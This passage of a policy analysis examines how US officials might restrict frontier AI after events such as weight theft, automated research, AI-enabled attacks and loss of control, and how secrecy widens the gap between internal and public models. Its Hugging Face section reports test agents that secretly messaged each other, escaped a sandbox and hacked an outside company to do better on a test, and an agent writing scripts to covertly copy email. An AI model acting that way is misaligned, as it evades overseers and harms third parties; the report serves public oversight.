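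In other cases, the evidence of the labs' influence rests on timing and resemblance. The 2025 Action Plan encouraged exports and open models, as several companies had wanted, but Trump's advisers already favoured both. The White House Accord came about two weeks after Amodei's September essay and called for outside evaluators, as he had. Thayer wrote in Townhall that industry helped shape the Accord. But by then AI agents had broken into several organisations' systems, which could have persuaded officials without any lobbying.

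Some requests failed. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports. At the United Nations, Trump dismissed safety warnings as a "hoax", according to Fladgate. Beijing called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Anthropic also campaigned against selling advanced chips to China, but Trump approved sales of the H200 in December 2025.

Congress has been more receptive. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that members had put forward by early December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. All three resemble Anthropic's June proposal, though that doesn't show that Anthropic's lobbying produced them. The MONITOR Act goes further and would require labs to get approval before releasing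 an advanced model. If any of the three passed, officials could keep a privately built model from American customers, a power existing law doesn't clearly give them.

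## Events that could turn policy from spreading AI to restricting it

The bills before Congress would give officials a clear power to block models, but an emergency could change policy before any of them passes. In June the Commerce Department took Anthropic's newest models off the market in an evening by sending a letter. Six kinds of event could persuade officials to do something similar for longer: the theft of a model's weights, a visible jump in automated research, a serious attack carried out with AI, models acting outside their developers' control, a rival catching up, and a military crisis. Milder versions of most of these happened in 2025 or 2026, and the official responses are the best guide to what officials might do after a worse one.

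### Stolen weights

Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* both expect the theft of a model to bring the government into the labs. Officials who learned that China had copied a model would probably demand much stronger security before the lab trained its next one. If they demanded protection against the strongest states, the lab might be unable to sell that next model, because nobody has yet worked out how to serve ordinary customers at that level of security.

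After the November 2026 elections, 80,000 Hours claimed on its podcast that it seems "entirely possible" that the Chinese government "can and is stealing model weights" from American companies. If so, the Chinese government would have fuller access to frontier models than the US government does. The episode gave no evidence for the claim and did not distinguish between whether China could steal weights and whether it does.

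China could probably steal a frontier model's weights. Neither RAND's 2024 study nor Anthropic's account of its 2025 safeguards suggested that a lab could stop a determined state from doing so, and no lab has since published an outside test showing that it can.

There is much less evidence that China has taken the weights of a frontier model. The best-documented theft from an American AI company concerns hardware. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for copying thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while he secretly worked with Chinese firms. Weights have also been leaked without espionage. In January 2024 an employee of a Mistral customer leaked one of the French lab's early models online, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak. Harris and Harris make the strongest claim, that China has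 spies in every frontier lab, but even if they are right, those spies haven't necessarily copied a model.

American officials' public accusations concern distillation. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign actors were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract abilities from American models, according to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and the FBI made the same accusation against Chinese companies in September. A lab that already had Claude's weights would have little reason to query the model through thousands of fraudulent accounts. This suggests that the Chinese labs involved did not have the weights, although an intelligence agency that had stolen them might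 not share them with a commercial lab.

China could plausibly carry out such a theft, but no public evidence shows that it has. The lack of evidence is only weak reassurance, because a successful spy would hide the theft and a lab might never notice it.

In response to distillation, Kratsios promised that the government would share intelligence with the labs, develop joint countermeasures with them and look for ways to act against those responsible. Harsher measures could follow if these fail. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that labs may be able to stop direct campaigns fairly easily but will struggle to stop rivals from buying other people's conversations with a model. Blocking Chinese customers would not prevent such purchases, so an official determined to stop them would have to limit sales to people who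 had done nothing wrong.

### A jump in automated research

If officials came to believe that a model could build its own successor, they might tell the lab to keep the model internal, because each month of lead would matter more. Many developments in the autumn of 2026 could encourage this belief, including OpenAI's research intern and METR's findings on Anthropic.

On September 8 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said he expected progress could continue until AI was improving itself and worried that nobody was prepared, according to Știrile ProTV's *Trump respinge scenariul extincției provocate de AI*.

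*‘It’s going to be fine’* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites an industry source who said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Office of the National Cyber Director were the most worried about an unchecked intelligence explosion. The source described most of the administration as "accelerationist".

Trump said he had no concerns about the pace of progress, only about losing to China, and called people who wanted a slowdown a negative force (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Vice-President JD Vance said that AI companies asking for regulation looked to him like a Trojan horse (24 Chasa, *Тръмп се обяви за човек с високо IQ*). David Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). If an administration suspects that a warning is a commercial trick,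 it has little reason to classify anything in response.

On September 28, Pachocki joined the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others in publicly warning about the pace of AI development. Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord the next day, probably too soon for it to be a response. None of the Accord's four layers of control limits automated research, and no restriction on a model is publicly known to have followed the warning.

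In late November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reports that he expects models to automate AI research, which he considers far easier than proving the Riemann Hypothesis, and that a mathematician had just claimed to have solved that famous problem with Claude's help. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement".

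Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona took Wang's warning seriously and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders repeated similar demands, according to Common Dreams. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, criticized Wang for not saying that Meta would slow down or that the government should force it to. Secrecy would satisfy none of these critics, because the research would continue where they couldn't see it.

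### Attacks carried out with AI

If someone used a public model to shut down hospitals or a power grid, officials could order the lab to withdraw it or limit it to approved customers. The June order imposed such restrictions based on what a model might do, so an order issued after an actual attack could last longer.

The clearest real case did not turn policy towards restriction. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it judged to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them, with AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic closed the accounts and warned the victims, and a House committee asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify, but Claude stayed on sale.

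A year later the FBI warned that hackers were automating break-ins with ARTEX, a free AI tool. AND Magazine's *Part 2* describes the alert and two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites. Federal agencies told organisations to fix the PHP flaws immediately or take the affected systems offline. Officials could not have withdrawn ARTEX because its code is public. The security firm Calif had found one of the PHP flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model the White House had limited to about 20 customers in June. If that limit had lasted, Calif might not have had access to it.

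Officials could also react to an attack that never happened. In November, technical failures disrupted Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that a contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence might be responsible. Mullin had no evidence for this theory and was 98% certain that the outages were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators instead pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. The government did not restrict any models over the outages.

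### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents were supposed to work separately inside a sealed test environment. Without being told to, they found ways to exchange messages, got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to do better on the test. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research later estimated that about 700 agents took part.

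| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | An OpenAI monitoring tool flags earlier misbehaviour by agents, but the test continues |
| July 4 | An internal service that the agents had compromised fails, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes testing |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| July 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and connects it to Hugging Face |
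| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part |

The agents ran on two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had gone on general sale two days before the break-in. The other was an internal research model that only a few staff could use and that OpenAI considers mainly responsible, according to Otto (2026), in *OpenAI*. OpenAI also reported that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's settings and instructions. If so, customers were using a much safer version of the technology than OpenAI's researchers were.

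The White House's first response was mild. On July 23 an official told Reuters that Kratsios had been briefed on the matter and was "monitoring the situation", according to CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*. A day earlier, Kratsios had told a House committee that CAISI, the government's model-testing centre, could use more resources. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thought it would need closer to $100 million a year. Obernolte cited OpenAI's loss of control as proof of the urgency, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

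Other officials asked OpenAI for information. Fifteen state attorneys general requested more details in August, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, gave the company until October 1 to answer 16 questions and said it was reckless to have kept testing after the warning signs. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models, according to *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (Business Standard, 2026).

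None of these officials asked OpenAI to keep a model from the public. In June the White House had restricted GPT-5.6 because of what it might help people do. After the same model was involved in a break-in, there was no known order to take it off the market. Stopping sales would have done little about the model mainly responsible for the break-in, because OpenAI had never sold that one.

A model's escape from its developer's control may lead to more openness, at least towards inspectors. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026) argued that Congress should replace voluntary safety practices with enforceable standards. The case for compulsory reporting became stronger in September, when outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had used other unauthorised message boards across the internet. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz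 (2026) concluded from the available evidence that OpenAI had known about these boards before the Hugging Face break-in and had left them out of METR and Redwood's investigation. He wants mandatory disclosure of rogue AI activity.

The government has moved slightly in this direction. Trump's Super Intelligence Force is to study incident reporting and consider how officials could respond better under their existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). But the public may never see reports that go only to officials. An incident could also expose a weakness that attackers could exploit, which would give officials a good reason to keep some details secret.

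OpenAI has continued to disclose some incidents voluntarily. On November 18 it reported that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*). The company might stop making such disclosures if a worse incident exposed it to lawsuits or a forced shutdown.

### A rival drawing level

When a rival catches up, officials may blame leaks and demand more secrecy. They may also conclude that holding back American models only gives customers to the rival. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to match the best American ones, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. The scare produced elements of both responses. By July the administration had blocked Nvidia's H20 sales to China, allowed them again and come out in favour of exports and open-weight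 models.

The administration's reasoning has usually favoured speed. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models about six and a half months behind America's. It also quotes Sacks's estimate of six to nine months, from which he concluded that "every month counts". Trump claimed in September that the lead was about a year. A smaller lead gives more reason to fear a leak, but Sacks used his estimate to argue against slowing down.

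A rival's open-weight model also makes secrecy less useful. Withholding an American model can keep its abilities from attackers only until they can download something equally good. By the six-and-a-half-month estimate, a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would be available from China around late October. American rules can't prevent this. When security researchers got two of Moonshot's Kimi models to give detailed instructions for making biological weapons, Moonshot itself began an internal review of its safeguards, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un model chinez de IA a oferit instrucțiuni pentru arme biologice*.

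The American advantage in chips is more durable. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power. China's progress would be a stronger argument for restricting American models if Chinese labs stopped publishing theirs. Attackers would then have no equivalent Chinese model to download, and American labs would risk losing fewer foreign customers by delaying releases.

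### A military crisis

War led physicists to accept secrecy in 1940, and it could lead officials who now want to sell AI widely to restrict it. In a confrontation over Taiwan, for example, the Pentagon might claim much of the labs' computing power under the Defense Production Act. It might also ask the labs to delay a model that could find weaknesses in Chinese weapons or communications, since releasing it would help China fix them.

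The closest case to a wartime order to withhold a model is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials removed Claude from defence work but did not try to withdraw it from the public. The D.C. Circuit was reluctant to suspend the Pentagon's action. If judges are equally reluctant to suspend a wartime order, it could still be in force after newer models have overtaken the one withheld.

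### What the 2026 restrictions followed

The government restricted access to American frontier models twice in 2026, both times over hacking. Amazon's jailbreak prompted the order against Anthropic's models, and the government made its request to OpenAI because GPT-5.6 seemed to match Mythos. The benchmark in Trump's June order also measures only hacking.

Doubts about safeguards only partly explain the restrictions. They were central to the order against Fable 5, but no flaw in safeguards is publicly known to have prompted the request over GPT-5.6. The models' hacking ability alone doesn't explain the restrictions either, since the government's review did not stop OpenAI from releasing the riskier GPT-6 Astra in September. By then officials had a procedure for examining new models, which they had lacked in June. Officials' surprise may have contributed as much to the earlier restrictions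 as the danger did.

Faster AI research does not seem to have been the cause, because officials left releases to the labs in the autumn instead of becoming stricter as evidence of the speedup grew. The most plausible counterexample is that the United States tightened its chip rules on November 16, soon after METR's findings, and so limited Chinese firms' access to the computing power that automated research needs. But it has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, and the new rules didn't stop anyone from using an American model.

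Bessent's reported worry about an intelligence explosion may be another counterexample, though it became public three months after the June restrictions. According to 24 Chasa, Trump boasted on September 14 that his administration had stopped AI companies, including Anthropic, from doing bad or potentially bad things. He was presumably referring to the June order, but he did not mention automated research.

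A grudge against Anthropic could help explain why officials treated it more harshly than OpenAI, but not why they restricted OpenAI at all.

Two restrictions by the same administration in the same month are a small sample, and officials may have had reasons they never made public. Because models that are good at hacking also tend to be good at AI research, the government could withhold the best models for AI research without deciding that automated research was a threat.

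### The new Congress

The Congress elected in November 2026 first meets in January 2027, a few weeks before the Super Intelligence Force's report is due. According to 80,000 Hours, Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Overcome a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
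| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | up to 40 |

Several Republican senators already favour action on AI, so 60 Senate votes look achievable. Overriding a veto from Trump, who opposes binding rules, would be much harder. Four in five Americans want safety rules even if the rules slow development, and 67% think AI is advancing too quickly, while 2% think it is advancing too slowly. 80,000 Hours wants Congress to slow the AI race, but it doubts that strong rules could win enough votes without another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face break-in.

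Congress has ways around a veto. It can attach AI provisions to the annual defence bill or to bills that fund the government, which are hard for a president to reject. Committees can question lab staff under oath about which models they are training and what their safety tests found. The public would then learn more about internal models. Laws that protect whistleblowers or require labs to report incidents to Congress might have the same effect.

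Protection against theft is also popular in both parties. 80,000 Hours suggests a law requiring labs to fix their security before they train more powerful models. If Congress set the standard at SL5, the law could keep the public from using the best models for years, even if members voted for it only to stop China from stealing them.

If a president imposed a long secrecy restriction under export law, Congress could pass a bill to lift it, but the president could veto the bill. A simple majority in one chamber could still hold hearings about the restriction, and Congress could try to block money for enforcing it.

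A disaster would change governments' calculations about spreading AI. 80,000 Hours expects that many voters and politicians would want to interfere with AI companies for its own sake after a bad enough disaster, and that the popular demand would be to ban superintelligence. People who had just learned what labs were building out of public view might still be hard to persuade that more secrecy was the answer.

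### Signs of a change in policy

| Observable sign | What it would suggest | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors or an intelligence agency name a frontier model whose weights China has stolen | Strict security rules, possibly strict enough to limit sales | No public case; official accusations concern distillation |
| The government's review adds a test of automated research | Officials see faster research as a security matter in itself | The June order's benchmark covers only hacking |
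| Commerce sends another lab a letter like Anthropic's | Export orders are becoming a routine way to restrict models | One known order, lifted after 18 days |
| Officials keep a model with approved customers for more than four months | Restriction lasts longer than the average lag of open-weight models | GPT-5.6 reached most customers after 13 days |
| A law or major contract requires SL5 | Labs may keep their best models off public servers | Draft guidance that labs can ignore |
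| Chinese labs stop publishing the weights of their best models | Withholding American models becomes more useful | Most leading Chinese labs still publish them |
| Labs must report incidents, and officials publish the reports | Loss of control is leading to openness | The Super Intelligence Force is studying incident reporting |
| The defence bill sets security standards for frontier labs | Congress is working around the veto | Suggested by 80,000 Hours as a route for AI measures |

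## What secrecy would do to the gap between internal and public models

If an emergency led officials to hold back a model, the public would fall further behind the labs' staff, who already use better models than anyone else. The increase in the gap would depend on how long the delay lasted, how fast research was moving, and whether the restriction also applied to staff.

### How large the gap is

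The America First Policy Institute estimates that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026, but it gives no method or source. It explains that there is always some lead because, after training, a lab's staff spend weeks teaching the model to refuse harmful requests, building systems that make it cheaper to run, and improving it at important tasks.

In *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders on Redwood Research's blog, Buck guesses that working inside a frontier lab is worth as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future of public news and industry rumour. Lab employees he asked gave a similar answer. His estimate is close to the two-month figure but lends it little support, because it covers safety practices and company gossip as well as what models can do.

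The histories of particular models are firmer evidence. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (miclchen) lists the dates on which outside testers began work before a launch. Buck and Anders add o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and the America First Policy Institute cites o1's successor, o3. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) takes the date for Mythos Preview from Anthropic's documentation.

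| Model | Earliest date known | Public release | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022: OpenAI starts recruiting outside testers | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | November 2023: an early version exists | September 2024 | 10 months |
| GPT-4o | Early March 2024: outside testing starts | May 2024 | About 2.5 months |
| o3 | December 2024: OpenAI announces it | April 2025 | 4 months |
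| Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026: Anthropic's staff can use an early version | June 9, 2026, as its successor Fable 5 | 3.5 months |

All five intervals are longer than two months, and some are minimums, since OpenAI must have had o3 before announcing it. But people are more likely to write about long delays than short ones. Competition has also made long delays harder to sustain. Buck and Anders doubt that OpenAI could still keep a leading model to itself for seven months, as it did with GPT-4.

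The same lead in months can also mean different amounts of capability, depending on how fast models are improving. Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's capability index, built from different benchmarks, so its scores aren't comparable with the public ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, scored 152. Anthropic's models improved at a rate of about 16 points a year between early 2024 and early 2025, and about 44 points a year between November 2025 and April 2026. Gaining nine points would have taken between six and seven months at the earlier rate and two and a half months at the later one.

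The gap has probably grown since early 2026. On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. The sources are anonymous and gave no figure for the lead. But their account fits METR's finding that Anthropic had three internal models better than any the public had seen, and Anthropic's announcement on November 30 that it had paused general releases.

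### What a delay adds

The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, or 1.25 points a month. At that rate, a two-month lead equals about 2.5 points. The table shows how the gap changes if a 30-day government review adds to that lead, and if research runs three times as fast, the top of METR's range for Anthropic.

| | At 15 points a year | At three times that pace |
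|---|---|---|
| Two-month lead | 2.5 points | 7.5 points |
| Two-month lead plus a 30-day review | 3.75 points | 11.25 points |

For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 differed by about 8 points. At today's pace, a 30-day review would set the public back by a small fraction of that. Faster research widens the gap more than the review does, and it also increases how much each day of review adds to the gap. A lab might use AI to finish its own launch preparations sooner, so its part of the delay could shrink as research sped up, but a review period fixed in law would stay the same length.

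The review may add less than 30 days, because officials can test a model while the lab is still preparing it for sale. If testing and preparation overlapped completely, the gap would stay at 2.5 points. But officials have reportedly asked labs to submit models that are nearly ready to launch, which leaves little preparation for the testing to overlap with.

Epoch AI's index scores only models with enough public benchmark results, which leaves out most internal ones. If labs began to hold back their best work, the index would show progress slowing even while research inside the labs sped up.

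### How rules about release can widen the gap

A rule that applies only to release makes customers wait while the lab's staff keep using the model. If the model is good at AI research, they can use it to build its successor in the meantime. The voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 works this way, since it covers models that a developer plans to give to outsiders.

A lab can therefore avoid the review by not releasing anything. Safe Superintelligence, founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has never released a model, and the America First Policy Institute says the government cannot see anything the company is building. A lab that sells models could say it doesn't intend to release a particular version, or alter a model slightly so that the version it uses internally is never the one under review.

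Few labs would give up their sales to escape 30 days of testing. A lab would be more tempted if it could earn more in the long run by using a model for research than by selling it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews in which 20 participants said clearly what they expected labs to do with a model capable of AI research. Half expected labs to keep it internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. Those who expected a public release cited leaks, the pressure to make money, and a culture of boasting about new abilities. Buck and Anders think the pressure to release would ease if one lab's automated research put it well ahead.

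*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out another gap in the rules for internal models: laws often exempt research from duties that apply to deployed systems. A lab could claim this exemption by calling its internal use of agents research, even if those agents write production code all day.

The America First Policy Institute proposes three remedies for what it calls the undisclosed-models loophole:

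1. Extend the voluntary review to internal models. A lab would give officials access as soon as a model matched or beat the best one the lab already had, however unfinished it was.
2. Make this compulsory. The president would require top companies to submit such models to the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies.
3. Ask for reports instead of access. Companies would tell the agencies regularly, perhaps every month, how their best internal models scored, how much computing power these used, and what security weaknesses they had found.

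Monthly reporting has the clearest legal precedent, because Biden used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to demand information about large training runs. The institute names no law that would let a president demand the models themselves. All three remedies depend on the government's classified test, which measures only hacking. A model that was better than its predecessor at AI research but no better at hacking wouldn't have to be reported. The institute wants tests for other dangers, such as biological weapons, once models become capable enough.

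Under the remedies, officials would learn that a model exists, which has to happen before they can ask a lab to hold it back. None of the remedies would by itself change when the public gets the model.

### Rules that also limit a lab's own staff

A restriction that applied to the lab as well as its customers could narrow the gap. The August framework may include one, if Nolan is right that it limits the lab's own staff during the review.

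The evidence for that reading is thin. Nolan relied on a single report, Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which described a limit rather than a ban. A complete ban would also be impractical, because staff have to use a model to fix the faults reviewers find in it.

Even a complete ban on internal use would do little if it applied only in the last weeks before release. Suppose a lab finishes a model on January 1, uses it for a month, submits it for review on February 1, locks out all staff, and releases it in early March. The ban halves the time the lab has the model to itself, from two months to one, but the public still gets it two months after it was finished. If the lab would otherwise have used the model internally for seven months, the same ban would remove only a seventh of that time.

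The limit would make a large difference only if it began when staff first got the model. Amodei's proposal that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one would do that. The June export order did so only for Anthropic's foreign staff and only for two named models.

### Delays, weaker versions, closed lists and withholding

A short delay harms the public least. Most customers waited 13 days for GPT-5.6, which is about half a point of progress at a rate of 15 points a year.

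A weaker public version leaves some users no worse off and others far behind. In Fable 5, the safeguarded version of Mythos 5, Anthropic blocked risky work in biology and hacking. Someone using Fable 5 to draft contracts had access to the lab's best public work, but a biologist might not have. According to the America First Policy Institute, Fable 5 was also weaker at AI research. If so, the public version was weaker at the ability that matters most to the lab's own lead.

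A lab could go further and sell finished products instead of access to a model. Some of Mills's sources favour keeping the strongest models inside the companies and selling outsiders the models' help with business, science or mathematics. Buck and Anders note that such products also earn higher margins and reveal less about the underlying model. Customers might get excellent results from a secret model without being able to test what else it could do.

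When access to a model is limited to a closed list of organisations, the gap is between those organisations and everyone else. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), which examines Project Glasswing, reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, a hacking test. The best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic at the time, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 40.7 and 38.1. Glasswing's members could use Mythos Preview, while outside researchers had only the public models. Critics of a closed list therefore can't easily check whether the secrecy is justified, because they can't run the model.

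Full withholding would hurt the public most, though open-weight models would limit the damage. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were 8 points behind the best closed models on average. Internal models lead public ones by another 2.5 points, so people who had only open-weight models would be about 10.5 points, or roughly six to eight months, behind the labs' staff. The range is wide because Epoch AI puts the open-weight lag at four months, or six if an open model has to score clearly higher than the closed one to count as having caught up.

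If the labs' research then ran at three times the usual pace while open-weight developers continued at the usual pace, the gap would grow by another 2.5 points every month. It would grow faster if those developers had relied on distilling American models.

Not everyone could use the substitutes, either. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published its weights eleven days later, but it recommends running the model on at least 64 linked AI chips, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). A foreign intelligence service can afford that. A small hospital would have to rent access from a company that runs the model, and it may not be able to do that if the work involves patients' records. Withholding an American model could therefore delay the hospital for longer than the intelligence service.

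### Who can see inside

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, April 2025), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warned that AI companies would first use their most advanced systems internally. It called this internal deployment a key source of both benefits and risks, and treated its governance as neglected.

Laws on internal models have to define the term. The usual definition covers models available only to their developer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects this definition and proposes one that covers any model a lab uses for privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining its core systems. Under the usual definition, a model stops being internal the day it goes on sale, although thousands of copies may still be running the lab's research with far more freedom than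 any customer's copy has.

Three sets of rules already cover internal use to some degree: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Maheshwari and colleagues read all three as requiring developers to plan for, and write reports on, the risks of internal use. They recommend that whenever a lab starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it write a new report explaining why this is safe. The lab would share details about threats from insiders only with regulators. According to Buck and Anders, companies send California's emergency services office a report on internal models every three months under SB 53.

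These duties leave out much of what outsiders would want to know. IFP points out that neither state law requires a lab to disclose anything specific about automated research. Neither would have required OpenAI to reveal that an internal model had got onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face. SB 53 also protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers. That protection may be more useful than the law's reporting requirements, since a lab chooses what to put in its own reports.

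Several bills in Congress would require more:

- The FRONTIER Act would have developers send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report on an internal model that, without being prompted, had shown it could materially speed up AI research.
- The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees across the country who report security weaknesses or dangers to the public.

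In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies also disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

Foreign governments have been losing early access to American models. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Anthropic's earlier models before release, but not Mythos 5.1, which went to approved partners on September 1. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model when it came out. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relays a Politico report that the White House then asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their next models with the institute until American officials had tested them. An American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The institute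 did test GPT-6 Astra before its public release, which fits that policy only if American officials had tested it first.

The models in the September request went on sale on the 22nd, so British officials could at least study the public versions. If a model stayed internal, they would have no public version to study.

### Whether officials can look without hiding

A government can examine an internal model without keeping it from anyone else. The American review of GPT-6 Astra did not stop OpenAI from selling it, and METR published its conclusions about Anthropic's internal models.

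IFP's August 2026 recommendations would make this kind of access routine. CAISI, the government's testing centre, would place its own staff inside the labs to follow major research projects and see how the companies use their internal models. IFP asks for at least $84 million a year for CAISI, up from $10 million in fiscal 2026, and has previously suggested that it have 184 employees.

IFP also wants companies to publish the difference in test scores between their internal and public models, so that outsiders can follow the gap directly instead of guessing at it from release dates. The proposal's main weakness is that publication would be voluntary, and a lab with an unusually large lead has the most reason to say nothing. IFP worries partly that a company whose internal models were far ahead of everyone else's might gain a large advantage in business, hacking or persuasion before anyone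 outside noticed.

Critics could object that publishing the figures would help China. IFP answers that labs in both countries already understand most of the general science, and that companies can leave particular breakthroughs out of what they publish. A test score shows how good a model is, but not how the lab made it. Beijing might still learn from the scores how much it could gain by stealing a model, which could be a reason to publish them a few months late.

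A more serious difficulty is that an agency with access to internal models may have its own reasons to keep them secret. An agency that only tests models has little to gain from secrecy, but the NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems. A model that finds unknown weaknesses is more valuable to the NSA while nobody else can use the model to repair them. The America First Policy Institute wants the NSA to have internal models partly so that it can use them, and calls hacking abilities at the level of Mythos 5 "must-haves" for the security agencies. IFP's plan is safer in this respect because it makes the Commerce Department the lead agency and has the NSA advise on cybersecurity.

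Labs will also adjust their reporting to its consequences. A lab loses little by reporting early if disclosure usually leads to a short test before the model goes on sale. But if disclosure leads to months of restrictions, the lab has a reason to call its new model an unfinished experiment for as long as it can, and officials would learn less than they do now.

If only the government can see information about internal models, the public has to rely on what the government says about them. The FRONTIER Act's summaries would be confidential, and the reports that the America First Policy Institute proposes would go only to agencies. Publishing the differences in scores between internal and public models would let people see whether the gap was large, even if they couldn't use the internal models.
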